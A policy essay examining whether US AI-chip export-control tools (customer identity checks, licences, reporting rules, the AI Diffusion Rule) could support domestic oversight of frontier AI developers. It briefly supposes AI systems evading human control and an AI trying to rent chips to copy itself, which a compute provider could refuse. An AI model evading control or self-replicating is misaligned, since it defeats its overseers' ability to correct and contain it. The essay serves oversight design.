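# Using AI Chip Export-Control Tools to Oversee Frontier AI Development Inside the United States

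## What chip export controls track and what overseers of frontier AI need to know

United States export controls limit which foreign buyers can obtain the chips used for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). To enforce these controls, the government has built or proposed tools for finding out who buys the chips, who uses them and where they are. The American companies that train the most capable AI systems, known as frontier developers, depend on the same chips, so the tools might also serve domestic oversight, meaning government monitoring or regulation of those companies to prevent severe accidents and misuse. How useful they would be depends on what they record and what an overseer would need to know.

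### Why the United States controls AI chips

An AI model acquires its abilities in training, when thousands of chips repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers using a large body of data. More computing power, or compute, generally yields a more capable model. Governments can stop chips at a border more easily than data or ideas. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad controls on advanced AI chips, which it revised a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the 2022 rules barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, covering data-centre chips but not gaming chips.

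Last month, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS again justified its controls on the grounds that advanced models can support military and intelligence work, from weapons of mass destruction to cyber-espionage. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a broader aim of limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, for civilian as well as military purposes. In both accounts, chips matter because of the models people might build with them, and the case for monitoring chips inside the United States rests on the same inference.

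BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), decides on export licence applications and enforces the rules. Its main authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The mission statement beneath its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) lists national security, foreign policy and economic objectives, pursued through export control and treaty compliance. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.) The statement does not mention the safety of American AI products. The chip rules apply to exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so they normally don't cover a chip that an American company buys for its own data centre in Texas.

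### Three kinds of tool

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks require a seller to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. Banks do the same with account holders. In the chip trade, the duty now extends to the customer's customers. The remote-access rule of November 2026 requires licences when data centres abroad supply large amounts of compute to companies from China and other restricted countries. BIS expects a chip exporter to keep records of the foreign data centre's own checks, including whether people from those countries directly or indirectly own or control its clients. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter has a "red flag" that it must resolve before shipping (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

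A licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction, and the application gives the government information about it. According to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile, applicants for AI chip licences must state the total processing performance of each item, which they calculate by adding up the performance of the individual chips. BIS can also attach conditions to a licence. For some sales to China, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the recipient to screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access.

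Even an exemption from licensing can produce records. The remote-access rule imposed new licence requirements on chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts shipments to American-owned companies there if the exporter files a monthly report. According to the National Law Review, each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. BIS will receive a running count of the chips that American companies install in those five countries under the exemption, but it has no equivalent count for chips installed in American states such as Virginia or Texas.

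Location verification is any method of confirming where a chip is after it is sold. A licence file records a chip's intended destination, but a smuggler can later move the chip elsewhere. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks.

### FLOP, TPP and the size of a frontier training run

Engineers measure a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, and a chip by how many FLOP it can perform each second. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the operation's bit length, the number of binary digits in each number it handles.

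Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's product page lists its speed as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, marked with an asterisk. According to a specification table in the University of Tübingen's *H100*, that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high, about 989 trillion operations per second, and multiplying this by 16 bits gives the TPP. At 8 bits, the chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same.

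The remote-access rule applies when a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides a restricted company with access to more than 12 million TPP. Dividing by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s. (The Vanguard USA, in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relays an estimate of about 750 from the news site TechCrunch.)

The usual legal threshold for a frontier model has been 10^26 FLOP of training. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above that size. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data and for one another, so the table assumes they achieve 40% of their rated 16-bit speed.

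| H100 chips | TPP | Operations per second at 40% utilisation | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,800 | 4 × 10^14 | about 8,000 years |
| 760 | 12 million | 3 × 10^17 | about ten and a half years |
| 100,000 | 1.6 billion | 4 × 10^19 | about a month |

Developers don't take ten years to train a frontier model, so a cluster at the export threshold is more than a hundred times too small for the training that domestic overseers worry about most. The 2023 order also set a hardware threshold, which covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at full speed, or some 130 times the export threshold.

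The gap makes sense because the two thresholds serve different purposes. BIS wants to deny an adversary any militarily useful amount of compute, and 760 good chips can run existing models or train smaller ones. An overseer of frontier development cares about the few largest projects. An essay in Asterisk magazine, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, put the price of the leading training chips at $10,000 to $40,000 each. At those prices, 760 chips cost about $8 million to $30 million and 100,000 cost $1 billion to $4 billion, excluding buildings, networking and power. A domestic rule that copied the export threshold would cover many organisations that will never train a frontier model.

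Congress or an agency could choose a higher number, but the difference in units is a harder problem. TPP measures how much computation a stock of chips could do in a second, while 10^26 FLOP is a total that builds up over weeks. To convert one to the other, an overseer needs information that sales records don't contain: how long the chips ran, how much of their capacity was used and whether they were all used for the same model.

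BIS has itself used total training compute as a threshold. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it never enforced and has now rescinded, set worldwide licensing of AI chips by country and also covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, reports that BIS used this measure because it considered training compute a reasonable proxy for performance. Any such threshold quickly becomes outdated. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues reported that no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations, but that the training compute of notable models was doubling every six months. If that pace has held, the largest runs have since grown about fiftyfold, and 10^26 is now at the low end of frontier training.

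### What domestic oversight has to find out

An agency that wanted to prevent severe accidents and misuse at frontier developers would need answers to six questions:

1. Who holds large amounts of compute? Only an organisation with access to a very large cluster can train a frontier model.
2. Where is it? Inspectors need an address, and so does a court that orders a company to stop.
3. Who uses it? Many developers rent their chips, so the owner's name may not identify the company that trains the model.
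4. What are the chips training or running? Sastry and colleagues note that most AI compute goes to inference, the running of finished models for users. A huge cluster may be serving a chatbot to millions of people and training nothing.
5. How capable is the result? Training compute gives a rough indication at best. Better algorithms extract more ability from the same number of operations, and cheap improvements after training can change what a model can do.
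6. Do the safeguards hold? They include the measures that keep a model from helping with a weapon or a cyberattack, those that keep it under human control, and the security that protects it from thieves.

Export-control records mostly cover who owns chips, where they are and who uses them. Questions about training, capability and safeguards concern software and conduct inside a company, and a government might answer them through model tests, inspections or reports from the developer. How useful it is to reuse an export tool therefore depends on which of these six questions the government can answer with it, and on whether the government already knows the answers.

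### The case for reuse

The idea of using chips to regulate AI in general comes from research on "compute governance". Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen whose lead authors are from OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, state it most fully. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are hard to control because they are easy to copy and share. Compute is easier to control for four reasons. Large clusters are detectable, because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning a supplier can refuse to hand them over. Compute is quantifiable, as the arithmetic above illustrates. And the supply chain is concentrated, with a few companies controlling several essential steps.

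The paper concludes from these properties that governments could see who is developing what, influence who gets compute, and enforce rules against reckless projects. Its illustrative mechanisms include reports on training compute from cloud providers and developers, an international chip registry, and monitoring of what chips compute by methods that protect trade secrets. It cites export controls as proof that governments already practise compute governance. Its authors disagreed on which mechanisms would be desirable, and they discussed at length the dangers of privacy invasions, leaks of commercial secrets, and more power for whoever controls the chips. They advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone. A threshold of 760 chips would be hard to reconcile with that advice if applied inside the United States.

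The earlier Asterisk essay is more concrete. It proposes a registry that would list the owner of every advanced chip, using the serial numbers that manufacturers already apply. Officials would update it whenever a chip changed hands. Anyone with a large number of chips would register training runs in advance, stating what they planned to train, what safety measures they had in place and which tests they would run. As a weaker measure that governments could adopt at once, data-centre operators would report large training runs and check their customers' identities.

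Export controls come last in this scheme, as a "rather blunt tool" to keep chips inside countries that enforce the rules. The essay thus describes a domestic regime that export controls would protect. The United States has built much of the export-control system first, and the question is whether the same tools would also work for domestic oversight.

### Hidden buyers and known developers

One reason for doubt is that BIS designed its tools to find people who hide. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as Washington tightened its controls on China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in a neighbouring country. Lawyers call this remote access, which *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*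 (WilmerHale, 2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the chips. The customer on the contract may be a shell company whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, which is why so much of the November rule deals with indirect ownership, intermediaries and parent companies.

Frontier developers in the United States do not hide in this way. They publish and advertise their models and use them to raise money. According to the Asterisk essay, only a handful of companies could afford the largest projects. In early 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the cloud market outside China, and most major developers of large models either belonged to one of them or had a compute partnership with one. Cloud providers do not need identity checks to know who their largest partners are.

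Before the 2023 order, only the companies knew the details of their frontier training runs, and the government typically learned of a new model when the public did. On this view, export-control tools used inside the United States would track who has the chips, which the press already reports.

The objection is strong, but it proves less than it may seem to. An overseer can know that a company trains frontier models without knowing how many chips it has, where they are, or how many it has assigned to one training run. The list of developers may also grow, since better algorithms and cheaper hardware let newcomers reach a given level of capability with less money. American cloud companies also rent computing power to foreigners, some of whom may hide their identities as well as any customer in Malaysia.

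Customer records could also help officials audit developers they already know about. The Asterisk essay suggested that both the developer and its data centre register a training run, so that officials could compare the two accounts with each other and check them against the records. This is more demanding than the job BIS designed the records for, because an auditor would have to establish how many chips a particular run used and for how long, while an export investigator only has to find a concealed Chinese parent company.

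## Identity checks on cloud customers

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model. The proposal is separate from the EAR and is part of the Commerce Department's regulations on the security of communications technology, a programme that the Bureau (BIS) took on in 2022. Its duties resemble those that BIS now places on chip exporters, but they would apply to data centres on American soil, so the proposal is closer to domestic oversight than the chip rules are.

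### The January 2024 proposal

The proposed identity checks stem from two executive orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make providers verify the identity of foreign customers. In Executive Order 14110 on AI, signed in October 2023, President Biden also called for providers to report foreign customers that trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers run the same identity checks.

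The identity checks have no size threshold because they began as a measure against hackers. They cover "infrastructure as a service", which means rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software they choose. BIS read the term broadly enough to include free trials and proxy services. A student abroad who rented one small server would go through the same programme as a company that rented 50,000 chips, although providers could match the depth of the checks to the risk.

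Each provider would write its own customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a company in Jakarta, for example, it would collect the company's name, address, place of incorporation, payment details, email address and telephone number, and the locations where the company would use the service. It would also log the IP address, date and time of each access. The company would have to name its beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25% of it, and the provider would check them too. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. The provider would need a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity, based on documents or other evidence. It would also need rules on when to refuse or close the account of a customer it couldn't verify, and when to allow restricted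 use. It would keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

BIS wanted providers to hold these files mainly so that law enforcement could request them, and would not routinely receive them itself. Instead, providers would certify their programmes every year, describing their methods, the number of foreign accounts they had not verified and the tools they used to detect large training runs. BIS could also assess a provider's compliance or request an audit. Foreign resellers of American computing power would need programmes that met the same standard. If a reseller failed to run proper checks and didn't correct the problem, the American provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

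The training report matters most for frontier AI. A provider would have 15 days to file one after learning that a transaction by or for a foreign person could result in the training of a covered model. BIS defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by ignoring warning signs. The report would identify the customer, estimate the number of operations in the training run, and give its dates and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and list any incidents of unauthorised access to them in the previous four years. These last two items would be valuable to a domestic overseer because customer records rarely cover safeguards.

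BIS did not say how large a model had to be to meet the definition, but it promised to publish technical conditions later, possibly including a compute threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the definition could cover transactions involving all sufficiently large models. BIS borrowed part of the definition from the 2023 order, which covered models that might evade human control, automate cyberattacks or help amateurs make weapons, and a domestic overseer would worry about the same risks.

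Finally, the Secretary of Commerce could impose "special measures" after finding that a foreign person, or a significant number of people in a foreign jurisdiction, used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The Secretary could ban their accounts or attach conditions to them for up to a year, and could extend the measure. Providers with an approved anti-abuse programme could get an exemption from the identity checks but would still have to file training reports.

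BIS accepted comments until 29 April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule since. The 2023 order, which called for the reseller duties and the training report, has been revoked. But the identity checks rest on the separate 2021 order, so BIS might still be able to finalize them.

### How the proposal treats American customers

The duties concern foreign customers, but a provider cannot know which customers are foreign until it has asked everyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore proposed that providers determine whether each potential customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons", and use reasonable diligence to check anyone who claimed to be one. In its explanation of the rule, BIS said providers would collect the minimum data from all prospective customers. It also asked whether providers should have to securely delete the data on accounts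 that turned out to be entirely American. Once a provider had confirmed that an account was American, the rest of the rule would no longer apply to that account.

The identification rules would therefore stop applying to an American frontier developer once the provider had identified it as a U.S. person. That term covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law and anyone located in the United States, including a foreign founder living in San Francisco. If an individual abroad owned a quarter of the developer, however, the rules would apply to its account again.

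To cover American customers, BIS would need to make only a few changes to the wording:

1. Delete the two clauses that release the accounts of U.S. persons.
2. Replace "foreign customer" with "customer" in the passages on verification and records.
3. Extend the training report, which now covers transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person", to transactions by anyone.
4. Publish the missing technical threshold and apply it to the identity checks as well, so that a bakery renting a web server is left alone.

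The legal basis would be harder to change. Both orders directed BIS to focus on foreign persons, and BIS relied on emergency powers that presidents use against foreign threats. A domestic version would need another legal authority.

In the proposal, BIS summarised public comments on the first order, which it had requested in September 2021, before AI was part of the plan. Commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, though some predicted that skilled attackers would get past any check. Most expected the rules to be burdensome, and some warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. Several raised European and Californian privacy law. Commenters also reported that providers had no uniform practice but normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Their support for universal checks is a weak basis for a rule about American AI companies, because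 they were thinking about hackers and BIS received only 21 responses.

BIS estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS didn't know how many companies the rule would affect. The low figure is based on 25 core providers. The high figure also includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, for a total of 1,837 companies, although BIS thought most of the resellers probably didn't resell cloud services. For both figures, BIS assumed that checking one new account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39.

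At that rate, checking a million American accounts would cost $39 million, and checking a hundred customers with frontier-scale orders would cost $3,900. Properly investigating a company that wants 100,000 chips would take far longer than 20 minutes, but so few companies want that many that the total cost would stay small. The cost of a domestic rule would therefore depend largely on its threshold.

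### Schemes for domestic oversight

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, built their proposal around such a threshold. They suggested initially setting it at the compute used to train models such as GPT-4, which was released earlier that year and cost $50 million to train, according to an estimate they cite. Cloud companies bill for chips by the hour, so they can convert a customer's bill into a total number of operations without looking at the customer's data. The provider would receive warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off access at 100% if the customer hadn't completed the identity checks. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier project or at least as much.

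Their checks go further than those in the BIS proposal. Providers would ask customers for the names of directors and senior managers, a general account of their plans for the compute, and, where relevant, details of anyone they sublet it to. Providers would then watch for changes, such as usage that looks like training from a customer that said it would run finished models, and report "high-risk" customers to the government. Most of the suggested signs of risk concern sanctions lists or ties to particular countries, so an American developer would show few of them. One it might show is a request for much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

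The provider's power to refuse service is the more important part of the scheme for domestic purposes. Egan and Heim suggest that if the government made leading AI companies' safety commitments mandatory, a provider could require confirmation that a developer was complying before supplying compute. They add that the customer's identity would matter for its own sake if an AI system tried to rent chips to copy itself, because a provider that dealt only with legitimate legal entities could turn it away.

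Cloud access also gives a government finer control than chip sales do. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that a cloud provider can restrict access by location or jurisdiction, whereas officials have no direct control over a chip after its first export.

A second design gives the provider four roles. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers should be legally required to do all four: secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do, and act against those who break the rules. The 2023 order had begun only with record-keeping, and the paper explores how to add verification and enforcement. It also identifies the tension between reducing risk and protecting customers' confidentiality as a critical challenge. That tension grows as the provider takes on more of the roles, because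 a provider can keep records without knowing about a customer's work but has to learn something about that work to verify it.

California's legislature passed a version of this idea in 2024 as part of Senate Bill 1047, a broader bill on frontier model safety, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill covered operators of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, the same hardware threshold as in the 2023 order. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records of its actions for seven years, give them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train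 or run models. These requirements would have applied equally to American and foreign customers.

Newsom objected to the bill as a whole because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Egan and Heim had accepted much the same point about their own scheme. They wrote that some models that need little compute already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but that a threshold low enough to capture every model would produce too much information to be useful, and other safeguards would have to deal with the small ones. This is a reasonable defence of identity checks, which are meant only to find large users of compute, but a weaker defence of a whole regulatory system that depends on the same threshold.

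Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. They expect the burden on cloud companies to be low, since their scheme would affect only a small number of customers at a few wealthy providers. They also draw a lesson about enforcement from banking. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act, and many banks ignored them. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators of a cloud scheme must be willing to impose substantial penalties, and they suggest rewards for whistleblowers. Enforcement matters a good deal for domestic oversight because the providers' largest customers are also the companies under scrutiny.

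### What a cloud provider can see

A provider knows who signs the contract and who pays. It also knows how many chips the customer is using, what type they are, how long the customer will have them, and how they are networked, because the customer specifies most of this in its order. If the provider runs the data center, it can also measure how much electricity the chips draw and how much data moves in and out.

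A provider that has billed a customer for 70 million H100-hours, enough for about 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, knows that the customer could have trained a model with that much compute, but not whether it did. Egan and Heim note that experiments and repeated attempts can bring a project's total compute to between two and four times that of the training run itself. A bill for 280 million H100-hours is therefore consistent with a final run of between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 operations, or with no training at all if the customer spent those hours running a finished model for its users.

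The provider can ask what the chips are for, but it has trouble checking the answer. Confidentiality clauses normally prevent it from inspecting a customer's code or data, and some providers offer "confidential computing", which makes this technically impossible. Egan and Heim suggested that the type of cluster, how its chips are connected and perhaps the pattern of network traffic could help to distinguish training from inference. Even if these methods worked perfectly, the provider would learn only that a customer was training a model, not what the model could do or whether its safeguards worked.

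A customer could also hide a large project by splitting it among several cloud providers. With a threshold of 70 million H100-hours, a developer that divided that much work equally among five providers would use 14 million hours at each, too few to trigger even the 50% warning. Bank customers split up their cash transactions in a similar way when the government began requiring reports on those above $10,000, and Congress eventually made the practice a crime. Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers share information to catch this kind of splitting, although competition law might restrict them. One possible solution is private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

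Splitting makes training harder, though, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, so developers prefer one large, tightly connected cluster. Orders of that size usually go through a sales team, which already has commercial reasons to check the customer. A secret newcomer would find it hard to rent enough chips for a frontier model without some provider noticing, and identity checks could help a domestic overseer learn about a developer it might otherwise miss.

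### Developers that own their compute

Identity checks cover only developers that are cloud customers, and several of the most important developers are not. Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design in its own data centres. Meta also builds its own data centres, and Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. The checks in the 2024 proposal apply to accounts, which BIS defined as formal business relationships for providing cloud services to someone. A company that trains a model on its own chips does so without such an account, so deleting the word "foreign" throughout the proposal would not extend the checks to that training.

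Other developers rent so much computing capacity that providers build whole sites for them. Oracle supplies OpenAI from a campus in Abilene, Texas, and Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, built a data-centre complex for it in Indiana. Such providers are hardly independent of their customers. A provider may have spent billions of dollars on a site for a single customer, and if it owns shares in that customer, it also gains when the customer's models succeed. A legal duty to report the customer's suspicious behaviour or switch off its chips would conflict with a large part of the provider's business. The provider may also have less reason to keep detailed records of chip-hours if the customer pays a fixed price for the whole site.

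Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out chips and also develop their own models, so a rule that made them look more closely at a customer's training would give them information about a competitor. Egan and Heim reduce this problem by relying on billing data, which providers already have, but this also limits what an overseer can learn.

BIS addressed some of these arrangements in its examples of foreign training. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer and provides part of the investment as credits for its own cloud. The investor must report the transaction if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a covered model. In another, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a third company's building. The company doing the training must report, but the building's owner does not have to. The same approach applied domestically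 would put the duty on an American developer that installed its own chips in a rented building, because the landlord would know little beyond the site's size and power consumption.

Egan and Heim saw the gap and suggested that large technology companies might also monitor and keep records of their internal use of compute, though they thought the government would probably need additional authority to require this. These records would close the gap in coverage, but the developer would hold them itself, and an identity check is useful to an auditor because someone else holds the record. The remaining option is to require developers to report their own training runs, as the 2023 order did. To check those reports, officials would need evidence from outside the company, such as the chipmaker's sales records or the power company's bills.

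## Licensing by country and by use

Identity checks miss a developer that trains on its own chips, because it has no cloud account to check. A licence to hold a large number of chips would cover that developer too. BIS has never required one inside the United States, but it designed something close to one for data centres abroad in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Last month it rescinded that rule and issued the remote-access rule, under which the need for a licence depends less on where the chips are and more on who uses them.

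### Three tiers of countries

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended the licensing of advanced AI chip exports to every country. Whether a buyer needed a licence, and was likely to get one, depended on the chips' destination and on where the buyer and its ultimate parent company were headquartered.

The top tier was eighteen partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A company based in one of them could receive any number of chips there after signing a certificate promising not to rent the chips to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The exporter had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS would by default refuse applications to export chips there.

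All other countries were in the middle tier. BIS would normally approve applications for a middle-tier country until the chips it had licensed there since the start of 2025 totalled 790 million TPP, and would then refuse the rest. The cap ran through 2027, and BIS could raise it to as much as double for a government that gave the United States assurances. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and a licence generally lasted one year instead of the usual four. BIS promised in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) to publish a dashboard with each country's running total.

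Smaller buyers outside the bottom tier could use a low-volume exception, which let each receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. BIS counted purchases by ultimate parent company, so a company couldn't multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. The buyer certified that it was under the limit, and the exporter notified BIS before any shipment that reached 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

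The table converts these thresholds, the trigger in the new remote-access rule, and the largest single-company quota into H100s. It again assumes that chips achieve 40% of their rated speed.

| Threshold | TPP | H100 chips | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | 12 million | 760 | about ten and a half years |
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | nearly five years |
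| Top-tier certificate goes to BIS | 253 million | 16,000 | about six months |
| Cap on a middle-tier country | 790 million | 50,000 | about two months |
| Quota for one approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | about nine days |

A country that put its whole allowance into one cluster could therefore have trained a model at the 10^26 threshold in a couple of months. The caps alone would not have kept frontier training out of middle-tier countries. BIS addressed training separately, in the conditions it set for the largest chip holders.

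### Validated end users

A "validated end user" is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so exporters can ship to it without applying for a licence each time. The general programme dates from 2007 and serves civilian trade in high technology, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024). BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended it to data centres in October 2024, and three months later the Diffusion Rule split the data-centre version in two.

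The universal version was for companies based in the United States or the eighteen partner countries. One approval covered data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier. BIS aimed to decide on complete applications within 30 days, and the company then had to give 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site.

The national version was also open to companies from the middle tier, but it covered one country at a time. Each company's quota rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a law firm's guide for middle-tier companies, notes that the 2027 quota was more than six times what the rule otherwise allowed for the whole country. The company's chips didn't count against the country's cap. In return, the company had to give BIS a list of its customers and explain how it would prove that the chips had stayed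 in the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

Universal holders had no fixed quota. BIS limited them by share instead:

- No more than 25% of a company's total AI computing power could be outside the United States and the eighteen partners.
- No more than 7% could be in any one country outside that group.
- An American company had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

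An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, such as India. Once it had 70,000 in India, it would have had to add about thirteen chips elsewhere for every further chip it sent there.

### What the placement limits would have revealed

These limits were shares of all the compute a company owned, so BIS could not have checked them without knowing how many chips the company had in the United States. It therefore required validated end users to submit a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" every February and August, covering the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. The item on individual data centres is awkwardly worded in the version on BIS's website, but read literally, it applies to sites in the listed countries, which include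 the United States. A second, clearer item requires a breakdown of the company's total compute everywhere outside the bottom tier, including chips awaiting installation, and an account of any chips the company had lost, broken, moved or resold.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives Amazon, Google and Microsoft as examples of companies universal status was meant for. Had they joined, BIS would have received a count of their American chips twice a year and, on the literal reading, a count for each American data centre. It could have seen how fast each company was building and whether any one site held enough chips for a frontier training run. The count depended on a chip's performance and owner, not its manufacturer, so it would also have included the chips Google designs for itself, provided they were fast enough. Identity checks on cloud customers would not have detected those chips.

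This would have been a partial registry of American AI chips, with gaps because it was a by-product of a rule about foreign data centres. The accounts covered only chips that a company owned. OpenAI's rented capacity in Texas would have been included in its provider's total, but OpenAI would not have been named, because BIS asked only national validated end users for customer lists. A developer that built only in Memphis and had no plans abroad would have had no reason to apply. BIS also could not have learned from the figures how the chips were being used.

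### The control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025) also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the preamble, BIS gave much the same reasons as for its chip controls, but added that advanced models could bring large benefits if held by validated companies working under secure conditions.

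An exception let companies based in the United States and the partner countries move weights to one another and to their own secure sites in middle-tier countries. BIS would refuse licences by default for users based anywhere else. It also claimed jurisdiction over weights that a foreign company produced abroad in a data centre using chips subject to American rules.

BIS knew that a fixed number of operations would become outdated, so it made the threshold adjustable. A closed model was not controlled if its training had used fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best openly published model on common benchmarks. Developers could ask BIS to confirm that a model was below the threshold. Weights that a developer intentionally published were entirely exempt.

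The floating threshold makes sense for an export control, because restricting a model achieves little when China can download an equally good one. It would work badly as a domestic safety rule. If the best open model can help an amateur make a pathogen, so can a closed model of the same ability, but the threshold would release the closed model from control on the day the open one appeared. A domestic overseer would also have at least as much reason to examine a model before its developer publishes the weights as before the developer ships them to a data centre in Poland.

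### Criticism and withdrawal

Much of the criticism came from or on behalf of friendly countries. Hughes Hubbard & Reed called the rule a "global rationing system" and compared it to the one the Allied Powers ran in the First World War. The firm warned that companies in the middle tier, which included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would have to race one another for their country's quota unless they won validated status. ArentFox Schiff, another law firm, pointed out in its alert *The Parting Blow* that every middle-tier country had the same cap, so India's allowance was the same as Malta's. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, wrote that a simple line around China and a few other countries had become a "sweeping, interventionist framework".

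Others thought the rule would hurt the United States. A public comment on the Cato Institute's website argued that the spread of American models abroad is itself a resource, since developers can collect usage data worldwide only if people worldwide use their models.

The Biden administration replied that most buyers would never notice the restrictions. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below the low-volume limit and would move faster than before. That is a good answer for a university that wants 500 chips, but less help to a government that wants a national cluster of 60,000. It also counts orders, while the complaint was about computing power, most of which may well be in a few very large orders. The Carnegie Endowment replied more persuasively that universal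 status let American companies keep investing heavily in most of the world without asking for permission case by case.

A domestic licence would not strain relations with allies or need country caps, but two of the complaints would still apply. First, a company that already runs secure data centres for the federal government could meet the conditions far more easily than a new cloud company, so a licence would tend to favour incumbents. Second, training compute is a crude measure of danger. The floating threshold only moves up, so it doesn't address Governor Newsom's point about small specialised models. BIS defended compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, which is a weaker claim than saying it is a good proxy for the harm a model could do. I think a crude measure is tolerable for a licence to hold a cluster, as opposed to a control on the model, because the licence is meant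 to identify sites where frontier training can happen, and the number of chips is close to the right measure for that.

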